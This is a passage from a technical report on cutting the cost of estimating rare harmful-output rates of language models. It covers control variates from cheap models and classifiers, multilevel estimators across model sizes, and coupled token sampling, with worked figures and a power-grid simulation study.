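If a target model fails once in 10,000 runs, plain sampling needs a million runs for a relative error of 10%. Suppose a cheap model has a recall of 80% and fails equally often, so its precision is also 80%. The product of recall and precision is then 0.64, which cuts the number of target runs by 64%, to 360,000. If the cheap model has the same recall but fails once in 1,000 runs, its precision is 8%. The product is then 0.064, which cuts the number of target runs by only 6.4%, to 936,000.

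Choosing a cheap model that fails more often, the usual way to raise recall, can make it a worse control variate. A copy with weakened safety training might share nearly all of the target model's failures and still be almost useless as a control variate, because most of its own failures are false alarms. These false alarms matter much less when a tester uses the same signal to select prompts.

The choice of β matters most for such models. Fixing β at 1 means measuring the average difference between the two models and adding it to the cheap model's rate. According to Song and colleagues, this gives a higher variance than ignoring the cheap model whenever Var(C) exceeds 2 Cov(T, C). For rare failures, that happens when precision is below about 50%. In the first example above, β = 1 leaves 40% of the variance, compared with 36% for the best coefficient. In the second example, β = 1 multiplies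 the variance by 9.4.

The usual measures of a classifier's quality, such as AUROC, are poor predictors of how many labels it will save. Chen and colleagues estimated how common melanoma is in a set of 33,126 skin images, where the true rate was 1.8%. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.83, meaning it ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 83% of the time. Its squared correlation with the diagnosis was below 0.05, and it reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed from 1,334 to 1,296. When they estimated the proportions of two common types of pancreatic cell, a prediction based on a single gene had a squared correlation of 0.97 and cut the labels needed from 785 to 325.

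A classifier with a fixed false-positive rate removes less variance as failures get rarer. With a recall of 80% and false alarms on 1% of safe prompts, it removes about 6% of the variance if the target model fails once in 1,000 runs, but only 0.6% if it fails once in 10,000. To keep removing the same share, the classifier would need a false-positive rate that fell in proportion to p.

### What the cheap runs cost

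So far we have assumed that the tester knows r exactly and that the cheap runs cost nothing. Knowing r is realistic if the prompts are a fixed collection, such as a month of logged traffic, and the cheap model is a classifier that the tester can run on all of them. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) describes this approach for video, where a cheap vision model helps estimate the average number of cars in a frame. The approach reduced the number of frames that the expensive model had to process by a factor of nearly five, though cars are much more common than the failures considered here.

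Otherwise the tester has to estimate r from extra runs of the cheap model. With n target runs and N cheap runs in total, including the n on the same prompts, the variance becomes

Var(p̂) = (Var(T)/n) × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

Running the cheap model on ten times as many prompts as the target model loses a tenth of the variance reduction. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the benefit of more predictions leveled off at about 10 to 20 per label.

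Let w be the cost of a cheap run as a fraction of a target run. Peherstorfer and colleagues give the best split of a fixed budget, which for one cheap model is

N/n = √(ρ²/(w(1 − ρ²))).

With this split, the variance relative to plain sampling on the same budget is

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(wρ²))².

In the example with 80% recall and 80% precision, suppose a cheap run costs a twentieth as much as a target run. The best split is then about six cheap runs per target run. Reaching a 10% relative error takes 467,000 target runs and 2.8 million cheap runs, which together cost as much as 607,000 target runs. This reduces the saving from 2.8-fold to 1.65-fold. Iyanda and Arief get 1.73-fold because their formula also adds the cost of a cheap run to each run of plain sampling.

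| Recall | Precision | Saving if cheap runs are free | Saving if a cheap run costs 1/20 of a target run | Cost of a cheap run at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 52% of a target run |
| 80% | 80% | 2.8-fold | 1.65-fold | 25% |
| 80% | 8% | 1.07-fold | None (5% more variance than plain sampling) | 1.7% |

The judge also has to read every reply from the cheap model, and judging a short reply takes about as much compute whether a small or a large model wrote it. Suppose judging a reply takes a tenth as much compute as generating one with the target model, and generating one with the cheap model takes a twentieth as much. With judging included, a cheap-model run then takes 14% as much compute as a target-model run, and the 1.65-fold saving shrinks to 1.25-fold. A prompt classifier doesn't need the judge because its flag is already the result.

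These formulas rule out the quantized copies that Kaya tested, even though such copies share so much with the original model. The counts imply a squared correlation with the original's failures of 0.46 for the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, 0.22 for its 4-bit copy, and 0.45 for the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B. Even the best of these would help only if running and judging the copy took less than about 15% of the compute of a run of the original. That is unlikely for a copy that uses a quarter to half of the original's memory. The failures in that study were also common, and there is little reason to expect a closer match for rare ones.

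The cheap model's running cost matters less when a developer can reuse its failure rate, r. A developer who tests a new version of the target model every week on the same prompt distribution can measure r once and afterwards do only the paired runs. If the cheap model has 80% recall and precision and costs one twentieth as much per run as the target model, this reduces the cost of testing each later version about 2.6-fold, excluding the cost of judging. The developer has to measure r again if the prompt distribution changes.

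### Proxies that stop working in the tail

A cheap model can track the target model well on ordinary prompts and still be of little use as a control variate when failures are very rare. Iyanda and Arief prove this for jointly normal danger scores like those in the previous section. Call the target model's score S, the cheap model's score P and their correlation γ, which is below 1. The target model fails when S exceeds a threshold κ, and the cheap model fails when P exceeds a threshold t. As κ rises and failures become rarer, the squared correlation between the two models' failures falls to zero, even if the tester chooses the best t for each κ.

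The proof works by showing that either recall or precision must vanish. The dividing line is at t = κ(1 + γ)/2.

1. Suppose t is above this line. When the target model only just fails, S is close to κ, and P is centered on γκ with a fixed spread. The threshold t is at least κ(1 − γ)/2 above that center. This gap grows with κ while the spread stays the same, so the cheap model misses nearly all of the target model's failures, and recall goes to zero.
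2. Suppose t is below the line but not negative. The cheap model then fails at least as often as P exceeds κ(1 + γ)/2. Since this is a fixed fraction of κ, and the tail of a normal distribution falls off extremely fast, the cheap model's failures become vastly more common than the target model's. Precision goes to zero.
3. If t is negative, the cheap model fails on most prompts. Using its non-failures as the control variate instead leads to the same conclusion as in step 1.

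When two jointly normal variables have a high correlation that is still below 1, many of the same cases score moderately high on both, but the fraction of extreme cases they share falls toward zero as the cutoff for "extreme" rises. Statisticians call this tail independence.

The decline can be steep long before the limit. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the cheap model removes about 26% of the variance when both models fail on 10% of prompts, but only about 4% when both fail on one in 10,000. Iyanda and Arief calculate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.98 would remove 54% at a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 38% at one in a million, so very close proxies remain useful at the failure rates that matter in practice.

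Whether language models behave like this depends on what causes their rare failures. If the causes are visible in the prompt and affect both models, such as an unusual jailbreak format that neither model's safety training covered, the cheap model can keep its precision however rare the failures are. It can't do so if the causes are specific to each model. The excess of shared failures in Chen's mathematics test is mildly encouraging, but those failures were common, and nobody has published the same comparison for harmful outputs at rates of one in 10,000 or below.

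### The ceiling from sampling noise

The other limit comes from the target model's own randomness. Let g(x) be any score that depends only on the prompt. Because g contains no information about how the target model's sampling will turn out, Cov(T, g) equals Cov(q, g), where q(x) is the prompt-level failure probability. From this, Iyanda and Arief derive

ρ²(T, g) = ρ²(q, g) × Var[q]/(p(1 − p)).

The first factor on the right is at most 1, and reaches 1 only if g is a linear function of q. The second factor is therefore a ceiling on the share of variance that any prompt score can remove. For rare failures it is approximately

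E[q²]/E[q].

If all failures come from prompts that each fail 10% of the time, the ceiling is 10%. Even a score that gave the exact failure probability of every prompt would save only a tenth of the target runs. The ceiling has the same formula as the recall of an exact duplicate, so it is again 100% for model A and practically zero for model B.

A cheap model that writes its own replies removes less variance than a perfect score, because its sampling adds noise. Suppose the cheap model is an exact duplicate of the target model, and failures again come from prompts that fail 10% of the time. The duplicate's recall and precision are then both 10%, so it removes 1% of the variance. Running it ten times on every prompt and averaging the results raises this to about 5%, but takes ten times the compute. The ceiling applies to models that sample independently. Giving both models the same random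 numbers can make their replies agree more closely, and a multilevel estimator can use this.

A tester can measure the ceiling before choosing a cheap model. E[q²]/E[q] is the probability that a prompt on which the target model has just failed would make it fail again on a second run. A tester who has found 20 failures by plain sampling can estimate this by rerunning each of those prompts 50 times and averaging the results. If only a few percent of the reruns fail, no cheap model that samples independently can help much as a control variate. The reruns total 1,000, far fewer than a pilot to measure recall would need. Failures found by a red team or a prompt filter would make the estimate too high, since those methods tend to find the prompts with the highest failure probabilities.

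### The grid-outage experiment

The most direct test of control variates on rare yes-or-no events comes from a study of a power line rather than a language model. Iyanda and Arief simulated a feeder, a line that supplies a neighborhood and a charging station for electric cars, and estimated the probability that it overloads on a given day. Each simulated day has a temperature, a forecast of the electricity load and a flag for storms. The simulator combines these with unpredictable random noise and records an outage if the load exceeds the line's rating. The full simulation stands in for the target model, and a classifier given only those three variables stands in for the cheap model.

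They set the rating so that outages occurred at exactly known rates, from one in 1,000 days to one in 1,000,000, and compared five control variates.

| Control variate | Variance removed at 1 in 1,000 | Variance removed at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecast above a threshold (Gaussian proxy) | 0.1% | 0% |
| Temperature above a threshold | 27% | 25% |
| Linear regression on all three variables | 40% | 40% |
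| Boosted trees on all three variables | 64% | 60% |
| Exact outage probability given the variables (the ceiling) | 65% | 63% |

The load forecast had a correlation of 0.61 with the load and was still useless, as the proof implies. The temperature threshold worked because heat had a nonlinear effect in the simulator, so the worst overloads tended to fall on extremely hot days. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, came close to the ceiling at every rate and reduced the number of simulations by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8, a modest gain for a nearly perfect classifier. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million outage to within 10% of its true value at 95% confidence, a stricter standard than a relative error of 10%, still required 150 million simulated days instead of 380 million.

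The unseen noise accounts for the rest of the variance. The ceiling rose from 64% to 79% when Iyanda and Arief halved that noise, and fell to 38% when they doubled it. They conclude that utilities should collect better data before they build better classifiers.

The classifier's training mattered as much as its type. Boosted trees trained on 10,000 ordinary days removed 34% of the variance at a rate of one in 1,000, 5% at one in 10,000 and nothing at lower rates, because the training data contained no extreme days. The results in the table come from trees trained on 10,000 days with deliberately hot weather and high load forecasts, which included hundreds of outages even at the rarest setting. They also trained the trees to predict the load instead of a yes-or-no answer, so they could use one training run for every rating.

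This skewed training doesn't bias the estimate as long as the estimate uses separate days drawn from the ordinary distribution. Testers of language models could similarly train a prompt classifier on red-team prompts and use it as a control variate on ordinary traffic. They would have to keep the two sets of prompts separate. Song and colleagues show on housing data that reusing the training examples for the estimate makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

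The simulator was synthetic, with variables chosen so that the ceiling could be calculated exactly. These variables also kept their connection to outages in the extreme cases, which nobody has established for pairs of language models. The experiment confirms the formulas, but it can't show how high recall and precision would be for a real cheap model.

### Too few failures to set the coefficient

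The theory assumes the tester uses the best coefficient, but in practice the tester has to estimate it. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, proves that with enough data the tuned estimate is never worse than one that ignores the predictions. When failures are rare, there often isn't enough data. In the grid simulations, when a sample contained only about two outages, the control variate could increase the variance, and the 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely. With about 20 outages, the intervals contained the true value 92% to 98% of the time.

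Work on small samples supports this. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) finds that tuning can fail to reduce the error when labels are scarce and the predictions vary little, as they do when the cheap model almost never fails. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyzes the error added by estimating the coefficient from the same few labels. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2) before the tuned estimate beats plain sampling, as Song and colleagues report. For rare failures, the number of failures is probably a better guide to this threshold than the number of runs. Using 20 failures as n would give a threshold of about 0.24, while using hundreds of thousands of runs would give one near zero.

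A tester can avoid the problem by fixing β in advance, using the precision measured in a pilot. The estimate is then exactly unbiased, and a moderate error in β increases the variance only slightly. With 80% recall and precision, using a β of 0.6 instead of 0.8 leaves 40% of the variance instead of 36%. But an estimate with a fixed β can be negative. If β is 0.8, the target model never fails, and the cheap model fails 12 times instead of the expected ten, the corrected count is −1.6.

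More fundamentally, a control variate doesn't help the tester find failures of the target model. At 80% recall and precision, it reduces the number of target failures needed for a 10% relative error from 100 to 36, but the tester still has to find those 36 by random sampling. If the tester can only draw enough samples to find one or two, the control variate can reliably remove almost none of the noise.

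Accounting for uncertainty in the estimate can also help more than the control variate does. Iyanda and Arief used their estimates to decide how much spare capacity to build on 11 feeders in Surabaya, Indonesia, with 10,000 simulated days for each. When they relied on the best estimate alone, 46% of feeders missed the reliability target with plain sampling and 49% missed it with the control variate. When they planned for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 24% missed it with plain sampling and 15% with the control variate.

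### Control variates in language-model research

Researchers have used control variates to evaluate language models, but mostly for common outcomes. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) estimates how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, using an automated judge as the cheap model. This reduced the number of human ratings needed by about as much as the theory predicts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers, worked about as well as GPT-4 as the judge, and a fine-tuned one worked better. In robotics, Parashar and colleagues apply the method locally, combining simulator results from similar scenarios to estimate how badly the real system would do in a particular one. They aim to find failures rather than estimate an overall rate.

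A control variate can also come from the target model itself, because sampling uses only one of the next-token probabilities calculated at each step. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use the rest in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. They start with a function that predicts, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have some property. Each sampled token can raise or lower this prediction. They compare the new prediction with its probability-weighted average over all the tokens the model could have chosen, and subtract the difference. This difference is zero on average by construction, so a tester doesn't need to measure a cheap model's failure rate.

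For exact phrases, the prediction can come straight from the model's probabilities. Re and colleagues estimated how often GPT-2 writes particular sequences of one to six words. Among the 3,700 phrases they could measure well enough, the variance for the median phrase was 1.2% of what plain sampling gives with the same compute, and the reduction was largest for rare phrases. A tester could use this method to estimate how often a model writes a forbidden keyword or a specific dangerous command.

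For properties of a whole text, they had to train the predictor on samples, and the gains were much smaller. They estimated how often a story-writing model with 8 million parameters produces texts in each of 64 ranges of a readability score, starting from 6.68 million generations and an existing importance-sampling method. The trained predictors reduced the variance by a median of 12%, equivalent to adding about 900,000 generations. Most harmful replies don't contain one predictable phrase, so a gain closer to 12% seems more likely when a judge decides what counts as a failure. The method also requires the target model's next-token probabilities, which outside testers of closed models usually can't get in full.

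## Multilevel estimators built from several models

Developers often have more than one model that takes less compute to run than the target model, such as smaller models from the same family. A multilevel estimator uses these models in order of size. The tester measures the failure rate of the smallest model, then adds a correction for each step up in size until the estimate applies to the target model.

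The method comes from numerical simulation. Tindemans and Strbac (2019), in *Accelerating System Adequacy Assessment using the Multilevel Monte Carlo Approach*, used it to estimate the risk of electricity shortages and sped up one calculation by a factor of 2,000. Speedups that large are unlikely for language models, because neighboring models in a family too often fail on different prompts.

### The telescoping sum

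Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of a small model, a medium model and the target model. Then

p₂ = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁).

The rates of the small and medium models cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. Each additional model adds another term of the same kind. If the small model fails 5 times in 10,000 runs, the medium model fails 3 fewer times than the small model, and the target model fails 1 fewer time than the medium model, then the target model's rate is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 in 10,000.

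The tester estimates each term from a separate batch of prompts. The tester runs only the small model to estimate p₀, and runs both neighboring models on the same prompts to estimate each difference. A prompt scores +1 if only the larger model fails, −1 if only the smaller model fails, and 0 if both give the same result. Using the same prompts for both models cancels much of the noise from the choice of prompts, as with a control variate.

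The estimate is unbiased whichever small and medium models are used. With only one of these models, the method is the control variate estimator from the previous section with β fixed at 1.

### Dividing the runs between levels

Call each term of the sum a level. Let Vₖ be the variance of a single result at level k, cₖ the compute it takes, and nₖ the number of results the tester collects. For levels 1 and 2, cₖ covers a run of both models. The batches are independent, so the estimate has

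variance = V₀/n₀ + V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂

cost = n₀c₀ + n₁c₁ + n₂c₂.

One more result at level k lowers the variance by about Vₖ/nₖ² and costs cₖ. If the reduction per unit of compute, Vₖ/(cₖnₖ²), were larger at one level than at another, the tester could gain by moving compute to that level. At the best split it is therefore equal at every level, which makes nₖ proportional to √(Vₖ/cₖ). To reach a chosen variance v, the tester needs

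nₖ = √(Vₖ/cₖ) × S/v, where S = √(V₀c₀) + √(V₁c₁) + √(V₂c₂),

and the total cost is

S²/v.

Plain sampling needs Vc/v compute, where V is the variance of one run of the target model and c is the compute that run uses. The ladder saves compute only if S² is smaller than Vc. Every level adds a positive term to S, so one level with a large term can make the ladder use more compute than plain sampling.

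Tindemans and Strbac note that large savings arise when each simplified model is much faster than the next one up and gives very similar results on most samples. Their simplest models also let them calculate the average directly, which removed the first term of S.

### What Giles's theorem assumes

Much of the method's reputation rests on a theorem by the mathematician Michael Giles about how the total cost grows as the tester demands a smaller error. *A multilevel Monte Carlo method for high-dimensional uncertainty quantification* (2018) states it for simulations of electromagnetic devices. Each level there divides the device into a grid with spacing h, and finer grids give more accurate results. The theorem assumes three rates:

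- The bias, meaning the gap between a level's average and the true one, shrinks at least as fast as h^α.
- The variance of the difference between neighboring levels shrinks at least as fast as h^β.
- The cost of a run grows no faster than h^(−γ).

If α is also at least half the smaller of β and γ, the cost of reaching a typical error of ε is at most proportional to

- ε⁻² if β > γ
- ε⁻²(log ε)² if β = γ
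- ε^(−2 − (γ − β)/α) if β < γ.

Plain sampling on a sufficiently fine grid needs about ε⁻² runs, and the compute per run grows as ε^(−γ/α), so the total compute grows as ε^(−2 − γ/α). If β exceeds γ, the multilevel estimator avoids almost all of the extra compute that the fine grid requires. Most of its compute then goes to the coarse levels, as *A multilevel Monte Carlo method for asymptotic-preserving particle schemes* (2019) explains. If β is smaller than γ, most of it goes to the fine levels.

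A family of language models doesn't satisfy these assumptions. The usual definition, as in *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026), requires the levels to approach the true result on every input. A finer grid does this because it solves the same equations more accurately, but an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family are not rough and accurate solutions to the same problem. On a given prompt, the small model might refuse, the medium one comply and the large one refuse again. Failure rates can also rise with size, as in the Gemma 3 comparison above.

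The theorem also concerns what happens as the tester keeps adding finer levels, whereas a model family has perhaps three to five sizes and ends at the target model. The telescoping sum still holds, so the estimate remains unbiased. But the differences between successive levels are not guaranteed to shrink fast enough to offset the extra compute that larger models need.

Copies of the target model with weights rounded to 4, 8 and 16 bits come closer to a converging series. But they all need similar amounts of compute, and a multilevel estimator saves much only when its lower levels need far less compute than the target model.

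### When the result is only yes or no

The variance of a difference between two yes-or-no results has a simple form. Let d be the probability that the two models disagree, meaning that exactly one of them fails. The difference is +1 or −1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise, so its square averages d. Its variance is

d − (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ d,

since the squared term is tiny for rare failures. The probability of disagreement is

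d = p₀ + p₁ − 2P(both fail).

Two models disagree whenever one fails and the other doesn't, so the disagreement rate d is at least the gap between their failure rates. Models with different failure rates therefore have noisy differences even if the smaller model shares every failure of the larger one.

Multilevel estimators work poorly on yes-or-no results, even in engineering. If a coarse simulation's temperature is off by h, the error adds a variance of about h² to an estimate of the average temperature. But if failure means exceeding a limit, the same error flips a share of results proportional to h and leaves the rest unchanged, which for small h adds much more variance than h². Elfverson, Hellman and Målqvist (2014), in *A multilevel Monte Carlo method for computing failure probabilities*, prove that the variance of the differences can't shrink at a faster rate than the bias.

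Refining each simulated case only as far as necessary avoids much of the problem. If a coarse run's error is known to be smaller than the distance between its result and the limit, a finer run can't change which side of the limit the result falls on. Only cases near the limit need the finest simulation. For a wide class of problems, the total computation then grows in proportion to that of a single accurate run. Testers of language models can't use this method directly because there is no known bound on how far a small model's behavior can be from the target model's, so a firm refusal by the small model doesn't prove that the target model will refuse.

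### Two ladders with worked numbers

Suppose a run takes 1 unit of compute for the small model, 10 for the medium model and 100 for the target model, and the target model fails once in 10,000 runs. Estimating that failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes a million runs of the target model by plain sampling, or 100 million units.

In the falling-rate ladder, the failure rates of the small, medium and target models are 5, 2 and 1 in 10,000. Each larger model shares 90% of its failures with the next smaller one. The medium and target models then disagree on 2 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.2 prompts in 10,000, and the small and medium models on 5 + 2 − 2 × 1.8 = 3.4.

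In the equal-rate ladder, all three models fail on 1 in 10,000 prompts, and neighboring models share 95% of their failures. Each neighboring pair therefore disagrees on 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1 prompts in 10,000.

The table gives the best allocation for a relative error of 10%, with variances in units of one in 10,000.

| Level | Cost per result | Variance, falling rates | Results needed, falling rates | Variance, equal rates | Results needed, equal rates |
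|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 1 | 5.0 | 44 million | 1.0 | 5.4 million |
| Medium minus small | 11 | 3.4 | 11 million | 0.1 | 510,000 |
| Target minus medium | 110 | 1.2 | 2.1 million | 0.1 | 160,000 |
| Total cost | | | 394 million units | | 29 million units |

The falling-rate ladder takes about four times as much compute as plain sampling, even with 90% recall at every step, which is better than most figures measured so far. It runs the target model more than two million times, compared with one million for plain sampling. The medium model fails twice as often as the target model, so the difference between them is noisier than the target model's own result. Perfect recall wouldn't fix this, because the two models would still disagree on one prompt in 10,000, and the top level alone would take 110 million units of compute.

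Plain sampling takes about 3.5 times as much compute as the equal-rate ladder. Most of this saving would remain without the medium model. If the small and medium models disagree on 0.1 prompts in 10,000, and so do the medium and target models, then the small and target models disagree on at most 0.2 in 10,000. Pairing them directly would take at most 30 million units of compute, compared with 29 million for the full ladder.

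The saving depends strongly on how many failures the models share. If the models have equal failure rates and share 90% of their failures, the full ladder needs 1.9 times less compute than plain sampling. If they share 80%, it needs roughly the same amount. The saving also shrinks if the judge takes 10 units of compute per reply for every model. At 95% shared, it falls from 3.5-fold to about 1.5-fold, because even the small model's replies then take substantial compute.

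Real pairs of models disagree more than the equal-rate ladder assumes. In the ladder, neighboring models disagree once for every ten failures of the target model. In Kaya's comparisons, quantized copies disagreed with their originals 4 to 10 times for every ten failures of the original. Models of different sizes would probably disagree more than these copies of a single model did.

### Too few disagreements to see

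When a ladder works well, the tester sees very few disagreements. The 160,000 paired runs at the top of the equal-rate ladder would produce 1.6 disagreements on average, with a 20% chance of none. If there were none, the tester would estimate a variance of zero for that level.

Tindemans and Strbac warn about this problem in grid simulations, where outages are also rare. When the estimated variance at a level is zero, the allocation formula assigns fewer samples to that level, which makes the tester even less likely to discover the mistake. They guard against this by assuming that the variance falls by at most a factor of ten from each level to the next.

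A tester can also bound the missing variance with the rule of three. If 160,000 pairs show no disagreement, the models disagree on at most about 1.9 prompts in 100,000, with 95% confidence. The gap between their failure rates can't be larger than that, which is 19% of a failure rate of one in 10,000. This bound is useful, but it is wider than the nominal relative error of 10%.

### Fitting the coefficients

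The telescoping sum gives every cheap model full weight, however poor it is. A tester can instead multiply each cheap model's result by a coefficient. Let X₀, X₁ and X₂ be 1 if the small, medium or target model fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then the sum of three averages, over separate batches, of

X₂ − aX₁, then aX₁ − bX₀, then bX₀.

The added terms still cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed a and b. Setting both to 1 gives the telescoping sum, and setting both to 0 gives plain sampling. *A weighted multilevel Monte Carlo method* (2024) fits a coefficient at each level, so the required effort depends on the correlation between neighboring levels instead of the size of their differences.

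As with a single control variate, the coefficient that minimizes the variance is close to the smaller model's precision. In the falling-rate ladder, the medium model's precision for the target model's failures is 45%, and the small model's precision for the medium model's failures is 36%. This gives a = 0.45 and b = 0.45 × 0.36 = 0.16, which reduces the compute needed from almost four times that of plain sampling to 1.04 times. Choosing the coefficients to minimize total compute instead puts no weight on the small model and uses about 5% less compute than plain sampling. The saving is small because these models aren't informative enough about the target model's failures.

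Approximate control variates generalize this idea to any collection of models that take less compute to run than the target. They are "approximate" because the tester has to estimate these models' failure rates from extra runs. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) explain in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that the collection doesn't need a strict order of accuracy, as long as the tester knows which model is the target. A developer could combine a smaller sibling, a quantized copy and a prompt classifier without deciding which is best.

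For each cheap model, the tester calculates the gap between its average on one set of prompts and its average on another, usually larger set. These gaps are zero on average. Let Δ be the list of gaps and T̄ the target model's average. Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification*, use the estimate T̄ + α·Δ and show that the best coefficients are

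α = −Cov(Δ, Δ)⁻¹ Cov(Δ, T̄).

The first factor corrects for overlap, so that information shared by two cheap models isn't counted twice. The second measures how closely each gap moves with the target model's result. A cheap model unrelated to the target model and to the other cheap models gets a coefficient of zero. Running it still uses compute but adds no noise to the estimate.

In the usual ladder schemes, each cheap model only improves the estimate of the next model's average. Gorodetsky and colleagues also prove that such a scheme can't reduce the variance more than a single control variate with a known mean, however many cheap models and runs the tester adds. Their own method avoids this limit because every cheap model corrects the target model's result directly.

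The difference matters when cheap models miss different failures. Suppose two cheap models each have 60% recall and 60% precision, miss the target model's failures independently and share no false alarms. A ladder can remove at most 36% of the variance, the same as either model alone, while using both models directly can remove up to 53%. Cheap models that fail in different ways may therefore be more useful together than several sizes of model from one family.

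These figures assume that the tester knows the best coefficients. El Amri, Mycek and colleagues (2023) show in *Multilevel Surrogate-based Control Variates* that, in theory, adding a control variate never makes the best estimate worse, but they note that this guarantee fails when the tester has to estimate the coefficients. Having few failures, already a problem with one cheap model, then makes every coefficient hard to estimate.

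### Giving both models the same random numbers

The ladders above assume that neighboring models share 90% or 95% of their failures on single runs. If the models sample independently, even an exact copy of the target model may share far fewer of its failures.

Coupling the models can remove this sampling noise. The tester runs both models on the same prompt and uses the same random numbers to choose their tokens. This changes how the replies are paired but not each model's own distribution of replies, so each model's failure rate stays the same.

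One way to correlate the outputs of two models is to sample from both with the Gumbel-max method, using the same random numbers. For each position in the reply and each token in the vocabulary, the method draws a random number g = −log(−log U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. It then chooses the token with the largest sum of log-probability and g. This samples each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Two models that use the same values of g choose the same token if they assign the same probabilities, and usually still do if their probabilities differ slightly.

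Suppose the first token alone determines whether a reply is harmful, and it can only begin a refusal or begin compliance. The target model complies with probability 1.0 in 10,000 on every prompt, and the cheap model with probability 1.1 in 10,000. If the two models sample independently, they disagree on about 2.1 prompts in 10,000 and almost never comply on the same prompt. If they share Gumbel noise, the cheap model complies whenever the target model does, and they disagree on only 0.1 in 10,000. This coupling avoids the ceiling from sampling noise described in the previous section, so it can make a cheap model useful even when failures are spread evenly over all prompts, as in model B.

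Maximal coupling makes two models choose the same token as often as possible. If P and Q are the target and cheap models' probabilities for the next token, the largest possible chance of agreement is one minus their *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. The procedure is the one used in speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster:

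1. Draw a token from Q.
2. Keep it for the target model with probability P/Q, or always if P is at least as large as Q.
3. If the target model rejects the token, draw a replacement in proportion to the amount by which P exceeds Q.

With more than two possible tokens, models sampled with Gumbel-max can choose the same token somewhat less often than under maximal coupling. But Gumbel-max is simpler, because the tester can run each model separately with the same random seed.

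Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested Gumbel-max coupling on comparisons of model accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. For a fixed prompt, coupling reduces the variance of the difference between two models' scores by twice the covariance it creates between those scores. They compared the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on multiple-choice college computer science questions with single-letter answers. Coupled sampling needed 40% fewer samples than independent sampling to estimate the accuracy gap to within about 0.034. For very similar models, the reduction in samples reached 75%.

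Coupling takes no additional compute, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues found essentially no benefit for very different models, whose scores remained uncorrelated. The models also need the same vocabulary, which favors copies and siblings over models from other developers. The tester needs access to the next-token probabilities or control over the sampler. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured savings for accuracy on ordinary questions, where right and wrong answers are both common, but did not measure rare failures.

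### Why long replies come apart

Coupling works best on short replies. Once the two models choose different tokens, they apply the same random numbers to different texts, and their next-token probabilities may have little in common. If the models have a 99.9% chance of choosing the same token at each step, 61% of their 500-token replies will be identical, compared with 0.7% if the chance is 99%.

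Replies can differ in wording and still get the same verdict from the judge. If the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, coupling may help even when the rest of the text differs. It would help less with failures that depend on a late step, such as a mistake an hour into an agent's task. Differences in early tokens can also change the verdict. Kaya's quantized copies missed some of the original's failures even with greedy decoding, which has no sampling noise for coupling to remove.

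*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one model's outputs differ between two common inference engines, the programs that serve a model to users. Both engines ran the same Qwen3-0.6B weights, but small numerical differences between them slightly change the next-token probabilities. For 500-token replies to one prompt, the total variation distance between the engines' outputs was 0.586, so no coupling could make them produce the same reply more than about 41% of the time.

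About half of the distance came from replies containing a token that was not among one engine's 20 most probable. The distance also varied with the prompt and with the number of replies processed together. It limits how often whole replies can match, but is much less informative about how often the judge would reach the same verdict. Still, a tester who wants tightly coupled runs should use the same engine and settings for both models.

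### Multilevel methods tried on language models

No published study appears to have used models of different sizes as the levels of an estimator for failure rates. The closest is *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which uses judges as the levels. It estimates the average score an expensive judge would give a set of replies, using judges of different sizes, judges with different amounts of reasoning, or debates between several judges.

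Their method chooses which groups of judges score the same replies, how many replies each group scores, and how much weight each score gets. It needs the covariances between the judges' scores, which it estimates from a small initial sample or an existing labeled dataset. If these covariances are known, no other method with the same budget has a smaller worst-case error. The method used mostly the less expensive judges on small budgets and added better ones as the budget grew. It had a lower error than existing methods in all three settings.

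A tester could apply the same optimization to models that generate replies, using failures instead of scores. But an initial sample of a few hundred replies, which is enough to measure how two judges' scores vary together, would probably contain no failures at a failure rate of one in 10,000.

Price and colleagues use multilevel estimation on language models to measure the total variation distance itself. Querying an engine twice with the same text can return slightly different next-token probabilities, partly because the engine processes the query together with other users' requests. This noise makes two systems look further apart than they are. Averaging repeated queries reduces the noise, and each level averages about twice as many queries as the one below. Neighboring levels evaluate the same generated text, which keeps the difference between their estimates small.

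This series converges because more repeats bring the averages closer to the engine's true probabilities at a known rate. A family of model sizes has no such guarantee. From one level to the next, the bound on the variance of the difference halves while the number of queries per sample doubles, which is the case β = γ in Giles's theorem. In theory, the total number of queries then grows roughly as ε⁻², instead of the ε⁻⁴ needed by the basic estimator with a single number of repeats.

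On replies of 2,000 tokens, the multilevel estimator reduced compute by a modest factor of up to about 1.3 compared with the best single-level estimator. The comparison favored the single-level estimator, because Price and colleagues chose its number of repeats with hindsight for each accuracy, while the multilevel estimator's compute included a pilot of 64 replies. The multilevel estimate also depended on the choice of top level. Ladders that ended at 16 repeats all converged to the same distance, but one that ended at two repeats converged to a different, biased value.

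## Using the cheap model to choose which prompts to test

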